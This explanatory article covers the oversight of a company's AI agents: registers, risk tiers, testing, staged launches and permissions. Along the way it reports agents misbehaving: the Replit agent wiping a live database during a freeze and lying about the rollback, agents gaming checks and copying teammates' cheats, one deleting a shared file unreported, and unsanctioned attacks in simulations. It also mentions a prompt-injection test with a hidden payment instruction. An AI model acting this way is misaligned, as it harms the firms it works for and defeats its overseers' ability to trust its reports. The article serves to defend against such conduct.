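# The safety officer for a company's AI agents: duties, powers and measures

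## AI agents in an ordinary company and how they fail

A safety officer for AI agents is the person in a company, whatever their job title, who is responsible for overseeing the agents it runs. An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that plans and acts over several steps to reach a goal. A chatbot asked about a late delivery replies with text, while an agent can look up the order, book a replacement, credit the customer's account and send an email.

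Most of the companies concerned are deployers, meaning firms that use an AI system in their own work, rather than providers, which make or sell it. A company's fleet is all the agents it runs, whether its engineers built them, a supplier sold them or an employee set them up. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 technology and business leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report. It found that 74% expected their companies to use agents at least "moderately" by 2027, but only 21% said their organisation had a mature way of governing them. All the respondents worked directly on an AI programme, which probably raises the 74% figure.

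### What an agent consists of

The example in this section is an invented wholesale distributor with 2,000 staff. It runs 300 agents, which match invoices to deliveries, answer customers, chase late payments, reorder stock and write code for the company's website. Together they carry out 60,000 tasks a week, or 200 per agent, which comes to a little over three million tasks a year. A task takes about ten actions, so the agents take about 600,000 actions a week.

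One of the 300 agents reorders stock. It has the parts listed in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, revised in May), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies deploying agents. The model is a general-purpose language model, usually rented from a provider. The instructions are ordinary sentences: keep between two and six weeks' supply of every product, and ask the purchasing manager about anything unusual. The memory holds notes from earlier runs, such as which supplier delivers late. The tools are connections to other software, in this case the stock database, the suppliers' ordering systems and email.

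An agent carries out a task in a loop. The software around the model gives it the instructions, the task and whatever memory seems relevant. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a query to the stock database. If it requests a tool, the software runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software stops it. An action is one tool request that the software carries out. The trace is the stored record of inputs, steps, tool calls and results.

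The model receives its instructions as text, in the same stream as database results and emails from strangers. Instructions make some behaviour much more likely and other behaviour much less likely, which is enough for most tasks. A permission, by contrast, is a technical grant that lets the agent read, write, spend or call a tool. Without it, the request fails, whatever the model has produced. IMDA also counts these access controls as parts of an agent, along with approvals by people and the logging that produces the trace.

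### What an agent may do, and how freely it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that people often conflate when they call an agent "powerful". The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. An agent may work only inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test area), or it may reach the company's internal systems, or outside services as well, and in each place it may be able only to read or also to write. Agents that operate a computer through the screen and keyboard have an especially wide action-space, since they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent chooses its own steps. An agent told to use its best judgement has much more autonomy than one given a detailed procedure.

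An agent's autonomy and its action-space vary independently. A coding agent that can search and read every file but write to none has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and change files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has little autonomy and a large action-space. In IMDA's scheme for judging risk, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. A company worried about the worst case should therefore look first at the tools its agents can use.

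Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The levels differ in where the approval gates are, the points at which an agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts.

| Level | When the agent must wait | The distributor's reordering agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
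| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | A buyer approves each database query and each order |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent checks stock and drafts orders alone; a buyer approves every order |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | Orders under $5,000 go straight out; larger ones wait |
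| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit its actions afterwards | Every order goes out; a buyer looks through a sample on Fridays |

At the first level, the distributor's staff would face 600,000 approvals a week, or 300 for every employee. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. So firms mix the levels. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about their organisations' practice, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Some 53% said their organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for riskier ones, 24% said they kept a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% said they ran their agents fully autonomously.

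The range of actions agents can take has also grown. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports on a late-2026 survey of senior leaders by the consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. In a separate EY poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large listed US companies, 91% used agents, and 85% of those users had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement.

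### The ways agents go wrong

Some failures are plain mistakes, such as booking the wrong date or calling the right tool with the wrong input. IMDA lists four further kinds: actions outside the agent's authority, such as skipping a required approval; biased actions, such as favouring certain vendors in procurement; exposure or corruption of sensitive data; and disruption of connected systems, such as deleting live code or flooding an outside service with requests. A single failure can be of more than one kind.

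An error early in a task can also carry through to later steps. In an IMDA example that would fit the distributor's warehouse, a model makes up an inventory figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little stock. A check on the final order alone could miss the error, because every later step may be correct given the false number. Agents can also work against each other. For example, a customer-service agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents follow their instructions, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it.

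When agents carry out many tasks, even a small error rate produces regular failures. Suppose that one in 10,000 agent actions at the distributor goes wrong, and that errors are independent. A task of ten actions then fails about once in a thousand times, so 60,000 tasks a week produce about 60 failures. Most will be trivial. In practice, agents that share a model or a tool tend to fail together rather than independently, so all 60 failures may happen in one morning.

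A breach is a task in which an agent broke a company rule or exceeded its authority, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is a breach or failure that someone or something caught before it did harm. An incident is a breach or failure that meets a severity threshold the company has written down in advance. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong supplier has committed a breach, which is also an incident if it meets the threshold.

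### The Replit case

The best-known agent failure in business so far took place in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune reconstructed the events from his posts. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period with no changes to the live system. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

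SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent had been instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reports that the agent was also told repeatedly to make no changes, and that its output included fabricated test results and fake data. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. He recovered the data himself.

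When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure". This is poor evidence of the cause, because the same model had just produced a false statement about the rollback, and IMDA warns that even a model's step-by-step reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database.

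Lemkin believed he was working at the second of the four levels, with an agent that would stop and show him its changes. But nothing in the system made it stop, because the freeze was only a written instruction in the model's input and the agent's connection to the live database still accepted destructive commands. In practice he was working at the fourth level, and he found out afterwards what the agent had done.

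Masad's remedies fit this reading. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him as saying this was meant "to prevent this categorically". This was the main fix, and it took away a permission that a more firmly worded freeze would have left in place. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them.

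Many companies still rely on an arrangement closer to Lemkin's. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its defined scope, 24% said they require a log entry, and only 11% said they block the action automatically.

### How often incidents happen

The published figures run from 8% of organisations to 99%. Nobody should average them, because they count different things.

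The highest figure comes from EY's first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey (EY, 2026). According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026), EY published it on 3 December 2026 and surveyed 1,754 senior business executives and government officials in 25 countries and 17 sectors. Of these, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past twelve months that needed intervention or remediation. EY's own summary uses the same broad wording, and EconoTimes noted that the survey did not assess severity. Read literally, the question covers the buyer at the distributor who spots a silly order in the approval queue and rejects it, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising.

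In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security staff, nearly two-thirds reported a security incident related to AI agents in the past year. Of those, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial loss. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey.

More than half of UK firms said an agent had gone rogue and affected their business or customers, according to figures from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, TechRadar). This is a stricter test than EY's because a mistake caught in time would not count. But "gone rogue" is vague, so two managers could describe the same bad refund differently.

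The 8% figure is the weakest of the four. It comes from *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, a summary by the software vendor Oriserve of research by the consultancy McKinsey. It seems to cover AI incidents in general, and no definition of an incident is given.

The survey results differ much less when the questions compared are more alike. EY asked organisations that had seen an incorrect agent action whether they had stopped every such action from taking effect. Among those without what EY calls an "agentic chain of control" (monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents), 62% said yes, so a wrong action may have taken effect in the other 38%. The equivalent figure for organisations with the full set of controls is 23%. In the Cloud Security Alliance data, 61% of nearly two-thirds means that about 40% of all respondents had data exposed, and the same calculation gives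 a little under a quarter for financial loss. The British figure, at over half, is higher than any of these. A fair reading is that nearly every company with agents has had to correct one within a year, and that between a quarter and roughly half have had one do something that mattered. These surveys do not show how serious those actions were.

Even that reading deserves some suspicion, because EY sells advice on AI controls, and Token Security and Dataiku sell products to worried companies. EY's questions have also drawn near-unanimous answers before, and such answers do little to separate well-run firms from badly run ones. In a survey of 975 senior executives in August and September 2025, EY (2025) found that 99% of organisations had suffered financial losses from AI-related risks of any kind.

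A more serious problem with counting organisations that had "at least one" event is that the result depends heavily on their size. If each task has a probability *p* of producing an incident, and a company runs *N* tasks a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the distributor has an excellent record of one incident per million tasks. At 3.12 million tasks a year, it has a 96% chance of at least one incident. A small firm with five equally safe agents, each also doing 200 tasks a week, runs 52,000 tasks a year and has a 5% chance. As fleets grow, the share of companies reporting an incident will drift towards 100% even if agents improve, so a company that wants to know how safe its fleet is needs a rate per task.

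### The job

The safety officer keeps a list of every agent the company runs, with a named manager who answers for each one, and approves new agents before they start work. The officer limits what each agent can reach and spend, and makes sure that people or software monitor what the agents do. The officer also measures how often agents fail, stops any agent that is doing harm, leads the response to incidents, and takes to senior management the risks that a business unit will not fix or has no authority to accept. Most of this work requires knowing which agents are running and having the authority to interrupt them, and little of it involves building agents.

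There is little evidence on whether companies already advertise for such a person, and the post has no standard title. IMDA's framework divides the duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users rather than giving them to a single officer. In a case study there, PwC Singapore divides accountability for one report-drafting system among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the engineers who built the system and the specialists who check its drafts. That seems sensible for one system, but 300 agents would need 300 such divisions, and the framework assigns nobody to look across them.

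Older industries have had to fill a similar gap, and most of the officer's working methods come from three of their jobs. A model risk officer at a bank keeps an inventory of the mathematical models the bank uses to lend and trade, and challenges each one before the bank relies on it. A safety manager at a trucking company is responsible for hundreds of drivers whom nobody can watch all day, and works from records, crash rates and inspections. A site reliability engineer keeps an online service running, responds to alarms at any hour, and afterwards works out with colleagues what caused them.

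## The register, risk tiers and approval before launch

### The bank model risk officer

A bank's model risk officer lists the mathematical models the bank relies on and has someone other than the builder test the important ones. For fifteen years the American standard was SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the regulators were reacting to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that had underestimated how far losses would rise together. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring obligations.

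On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the revision is more flexible and defines a model more narrowly. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators describe a comprehensive inventory of models as common industry practice. It should hold enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk grows when several models depend on the same data or assumptions, because they can all go wrong at once. The same can happen with agents that share a language model.

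How much attention a model deserves depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which the bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements ranks above one that does not. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

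Validation checks whether a model performs as expected, and it generally happens before first use. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and continue monitoring it after launch. If the business urgently needs a model before validation is finished, sound practice is to limit its use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. The same principles apply to vendor models, even though vendors may keep their code, data and methods private.

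Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get changes made. A junior analyst may understand a lending model well and have no stake in it, but if the head of lending can ignore the analyst's report, the bank has no effective challenge. At the distributor, the team that built an agent therefore cannot be its only testers, and the safety officer must be able to refuse a launch.

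SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance is also not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices that result from badly managed models. The OCC promised in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

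Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its examiners. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but for agents it is the closest thing US bank regulators have to a successor to SR 11-7.

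Although these bank regulators don't oversee the distributor, it can still follow the same steps as the bank by first listing its agents, then ranking them by the harm they could do, and then testing them before they start.

### Finding the agents

Many companies do not know which agents they run. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security commissioned, most organisations had agents they did not know about, according to The Paypers, and 41% of respondents had discovered such agents more than once. Even so, 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents. In a similar survey of 202 IT and security decision-makers at firms with at least 1,000 employees, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates found that 47% lacked an automated, central inventory of their agents, TechInformed reports. Cequence Security, which sells security products for agents, sponsored that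 survey. A firm that keeps a list by hand would count among the 47%, so the share with no list at all is smaller.

No single search covers all the places where unknown agents are found. Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had most often found them in internal scripts and automation (51%), followed by language-model platforms with custom tools and plugins (47%), business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows made by developers (40%).

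Credentials are the best place to begin. An agent needs a key, a service account or an employee's login to reach the company's systems, so the safety officer asks the IT department for a list of every account that does not belong to a person, showing who created it and when it was last used. Any account without a matching register entry gets an owner or loses its access. Agents that use an employee's login are harder to spot, but activity unlikely to come from the employee, such as 400 database queries at three in the morning, is a good clue.

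The officer next searches the company's network logs, which record which computers send requests to language model providers and how often. An agent that runs on a software supplier's own servers, as the built-in automation in a sales tool usually does, will not appear in these logs, so the officer also has to check supplier contracts and each product's settings pages.

Expense claims reveal some of the rest, such as a $20 monthly subscription on a salesperson's card. The American Banker article asks whether banks can account for browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. Many of these are free, so no one files a claim for them. The officer depends on staff to report those, and staff are more likely to do so if anyone can register an agent during a set month without getting into trouble.

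Comparing two searches also gives an estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the search of credentials at the distributor finds 240 agents and the search of network traffic finds 200, with 160 on both lists. The traffic search then found two-thirds of the agents that the credentials search found. If it found the same share of all agents, the fleet has 300. The two lists together hold 280, so 20 are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some agents are hard to find by either method, which is likely for those on suppliers' servers.

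### The register entry

The OCC's framework suggests much of what an entry should contain. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the system is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, the data and systems it may reach, the actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. An entry for the distributor's reordering agent might look like this:

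| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep two to six weeks' supply of every product |
| Prohibited uses | Adding suppliers; changing a supplier's bank details |
| Owner | The purchasing manager, by name |
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the stock database, places orders, emails listed suppliers |
| Who or what can start it | A nightly schedule; three named buyers |
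| Approval gate | Orders of $5,000 or more |
| Connected agents | The customer-service agent, which uses its delivery dates |
| Risk tier | Medium |
| Approval | Date, test results, conditions and expiry date |
| Fallback | How to switch it off, and who orders by hand in the meantime |

The model field lets the officer find every affected agent within minutes when a provider withdraws a model or somebody discovers a flaw in it. The owner has to be a person. A good test, suggested by the American Banker article, is whether the company could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. When an owner leaves, the agent passes to that person's manager until somebody else accepts it.

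A register that depends on people remembering to update it will soon be wrong. The simplest remedy is for the IT department to issue credentials only to agents with a register number, so that an unregistered agent cannot reach anything important. This does little about agents that use an employee's login, so the searches for unregistered agents have to continue, perhaps every three months.

Companies also need a process for retiring agents. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal one, according to The Paypers. The result is what the survey calls "retirement debt", where agents outlive their use and keep their permissions. At the distributor, every approval could lapse after twelve months unless the owner renews it. To retire an agent, the IT department first revokes its credentials, so that it can't access anything if a forgotten schedule still starts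 it. The owner checks which other agents used its output and moves any remaining work elsewhere. The company keeps the agent's traces and marks its register entry as retired, since someone may ask about an old order a year later. Finally, somebody tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

### Sorting agents into risk tiers

If a full review takes 40 hours, reviewing all 300 of the distributor's agents would take 12,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for seven people. Most don't need a full review. The OCC suggests classifying agents by the consequences of failure, how much agency the company has given them and how much human oversight they have, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

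Morrison Foerster counts nine factors in the framework, including reversibility, autonomy, permission scope and customer impact. A company with fewer staff than a bank can manage with four. The rule below scores an agent from one to three points on each.

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Writes notes and drafts | Changes company records | Spends money, writes to outsiders or changes live software |
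| Reversibility of its worst action | Staff can undo it in minutes | Staff can undo it with effort or expense | Permanent |
| Autonomy | A person approves every significant action | A person approves actions above a limit | The agent acts alone |
| People affected in one day | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |

An agent with four to six points is in the low tier, one with seven to nine is in the medium tier, and one with ten or more is in the high tier. But an agent that can do something permanent without asking anyone is in the high tier whatever its total. For example, an agent that deletes old personnel files at night, a few at a time, scores only nine but is in the high tier under this rule.

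Here is how three of the distributor's agents come out.

| Agent | Reach | Reversibility | Autonomy | People | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching: notes mismatches for a clerk, who makes the payments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Low |
| Reordering: places orders under $5,000 alone | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Medium |
| Customer service: answers 5,000 enquiries a week by email and gives credits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | High |

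The customer-service agent scores three for reversibility because nobody can recall an email that gave one customer's details to another. The invoice agent is in the low tier because the clerk releases the payments. If the company let the agent release them itself, it would score three for reach, three for autonomy and at least two for reversibility, which would put it in the high tier even if its model and instructions stayed the same.

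For a low-tier agent, the owner completes the register entry and runs a standard set of tests. A medium-tier agent also needs a reviewer from outside the team that built it. A high-tier agent needs all of this plus deliberate misuse testing, a staged launch and the safety officer's signature.

The points are only rough rankings, so severity and likelihood are added. Multiplying them, as a risk specialist might prefer, would suggest precision that the scores don't have, and the exception already covers the most dangerous combination. A bigger practical problem is that owners want their agents in a low tier, so the safety officer should assign the points, using the agent's actual permissions rather than the owner's description of what it does.

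### Testing an agent before launch

Testers cannot call a result a failure unless somebody has first written down what the agent is supposed to do. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready to deploy, starts by defining supported and prohibited tasks, data, tools, users and owners. Its test scenarios include ordinary work, edge cases, stale data, conflicting policies, unauthorised requests, missing approvals and tampered memory. At the distributor, testers might give the reordering agent last month's stock count, or a message from a warehouse worker asking for a $40,000 order that "the manager already approved". The agent should respond to either with a question or a refusal. The framework's possible decisions include approving the agent, restricting it, sending it back for repairs and rejecting it. Restriction will often be sensible, with limits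 on spending or access as a condition of approval.

An agent can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to repeat each case. An agent that mishandles a case one time in ten will pass a single test 90% of the time and five in a row 59% of the time.

Repetition matters even more for misuse attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred would have about a one-in-four chance of getting past even the most resistant model at least once. Testers at the distributor should therefore try each attack many times and in varied wording,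 for example a supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction to use a new bank account. They should also test the whole agent, not only the model, because a missing permission can stop a payment even when the model follows the instruction.

A clean test result can be misleading. When the US standards agency NIST reviewed old records of agent tests, it found cases in which agents had solved a task using information they were not meant to have. Someone therefore has to read the traces of successful runs as well as failed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search complete traces for actions outside the rules, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some.

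*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) relies less on a reader's judgement. It plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can detect automatically when an agent takes one. The distributor could do the same with the reordering agent. Testers would give it permission to edit the stock count, then ask it to bring recorded stock up to two weeks' supply. If the agent changed the count instead of ordering more goods, it would have reached the target without doing the job, and testers could prove this from the database log.

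Agents that work together also need testing together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94% when that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems. With an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen no cheat. The percentages will not hold for customer emails, because these tasks had checks that an agent could fool. They are still a good reason to test the distributor's agents with the shared notes and messages they will have at work, since an agent that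 passed alone may behave differently alongside others.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the customer-service agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. The safety officer wants to know how high its true failure rate could still be.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails a task, and assume that the runs are independent and resemble real work. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

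(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* runs with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

For 300 runs the limit is 1%. The customer-service agent handles 5,000 tasks a week, so 300 runs without a failure are consistent with up to 50 failures a week, though the true number may be zero. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks, as in the earlier example of the distributor's fleet, would pass all 300 runs about 74% of the time and then fail about five customers a week.

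| Clean runs | Failure rate below about | Most failures a week at 5,000 tasks | Most failures a week at 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 | 0.04 |

The same 300 runs are much better evidence for an agent with 200 tasks a week, so the number of test runs should depend on the agent's expected workload as well as its tier. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

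Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 60 cases repeated five times each, and the agent either always or never mishandles a given kind of case, the repeats add no information and the testers have only 60 observations. The limit then rises to 5%, and the ceiling becomes 250 failures a week. Repeats are useful for measuring how erratic an agent is on a known case, but testers can find a type of problem that nobody thought of only by adding new cases.

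Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take three million clean runs, about a year of work for the distributor's whole fleet. If an action would be disastrous even once, removing the agent's permission to take it is better than trying to prove that the agent never will.

### Launching in stages

Real work can supply the evidence that a test set cannot, provided the agent starts small. The customer-service agent might first draft replies for staff to check and send. It would then answer 5% of enquiries itself, or 250 a week, while a person reads every reply the same day. After four weeks and 1,000 enquiries without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 failures a week at full volume. Four more weeks at 25% of enquiries would add 5,000, and if those also passed without a failure, the limit would fall to between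 two and three a week.

Checking 1,250 replies a week at two minutes each takes one person about 42 hours. That is worth doing for a high-tier agent, because customers write things that no tester would invent, and an agent that turns out to be bad will have reached a few hundred of them instead of thousands. The calculation assumes that the reader notices every failure, but someone who has read 200 good replies in a row may well miss the next bad one. Testers can measure this by slipping in a few wrong replies before they go out and counting how many the reader catches.

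### A new model needs a new approval

All of this evidence applies only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The model is the part most likely to change, and Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, suggests how much difference that can make. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst results were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

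Small gaps between models mean little here because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the small number of runs nor these sales could explain a difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8%.

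These scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, which most of the distributor's tasks do not. If one task in a thousand did, that would be 60 a week across the fleet. At the tracker's cheating rates, the distributor would then have about one case every two weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 38 a week with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even if everything else in the register stayed the same.

Staying with one developer does not avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5. An upgrade can make behaviour worse, too. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the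 model attempts, not what a customer would see. A model can also do well on one risk and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, as Faisal notes, but several of them cheated more than their rivals. For an agent that mainly reads strangers' emails, that resistance may matter more than the cheating rate.

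An agent's approval should end when its model changes or when it gets a new tool, wider permissions, a new purpose or a connection to another agent. Any of these changes may also move the agent to a different tier. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions should not end the approval, or owners will stop reporting changes. If the distributor keeps its test cases and can run them automatically, a new approval takes much less work than the first. If the provider withdrew a model that 100 agents use, 300 test runs for each agent would come to 30,000, about half the number of runs the fleet does in an ordinary week. The high-tier agents would be re-approved first, with another staged launch, and the rest could follow.

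### Where the bank's method stops fitting

The models in SR 26-2 turn data into estimates. A credit model produces a score, and a person or another system decides how to use it. The validator mainly checks whether the estimates are accurate, and a bank can compare them with what borrowers later did. An agent takes actions, and an action can be wrong even when it is technically flawless. In the Replit case, the commands that wiped the database worked correctly, so a validator who looked only at the quality of the agent's code could have approved it. An agent's reviewer has to ask what it can do as well as how well it does it. This is why the tiering rule counts reach and autonomy, while materiality under SR 26-2 depends on exposure and purpose.

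Banks also have more control than the distributor over when a model changes. A bank that buys a credit model can usually keep using the version it tested until it chooses to install another. The distributor rents language models that run on the providers' computers, and a provider can adjust a model or its filters without telling every customer. The supplier of a finished agent can replace the model inside it or add a tool overnight. The OCC's framework makes some allowance for this. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks when they rely on third-party or continuously updated models.

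Contracts help a little, because the distributor can ask for notice of changes. It can also choose a fixed version of a model where the provider offers one, though the provider will eventually withdraw that version. The distributor also needs a way to detect unannounced changes, such as running the same 100 test tasks every week, with planted shortcuts among them, and comparing the results. If the rate of cheating on those tasks rose from 0.8% to 8%, the weekly count would rise from about one to about eight, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The safety officer could then move the agent back to the stage where a person checks every reply, and ask the supplier what it had changed.

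## Permissions and human approval

Weekly test tasks may not reveal that a model has changed until it has been working for several days. Permissions limit the damage in the meantime because they apply whichever model is running. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that software enforces over limits written into an agent's instructions, especially for riskier actions. The safety officer decides the limits, and engineers build them.

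### Limiting what an agent can reach

Each agent should have its own account. If the reordering agent works under a buyer's login, no one can tell from the logs which of them placed an order, and the agent can open everything the buyer can, including her email. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent was acting alone or for a particular user. The officer links each account to the agent's owner in the register. Engineers create the accounts and block agents from using employees' passwords wherever they can detect it.

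Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For each permission an owner requests, the officer asks which part of the task needs it. Engineers turn the answers into database roles and tool settings. The reordering agent's role might let it read the stock tables but not the customer tables. Its ordering tool might accept only supplier numbers from the approved list. After a month, engineers can list the permissions the agent has never used, and the officer removes them unless the owner has a good reason to keep them.

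A short-lived credential expires by itself, whereas an ordinary key works until someone revokes it, possibly years after it was last needed. If the reordering agent's nightly run takes 40 minutes, the officer might allow a credential that lasts an hour, and engineers would set up a service to issue a new one for each run. Anyone who stole a credential would then have less than an hour to use it. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies the same idea to its payroll agent. In IMDA's case study, the human resources director authorises the agent for one payroll cycle at a time, specifying which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer, and hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

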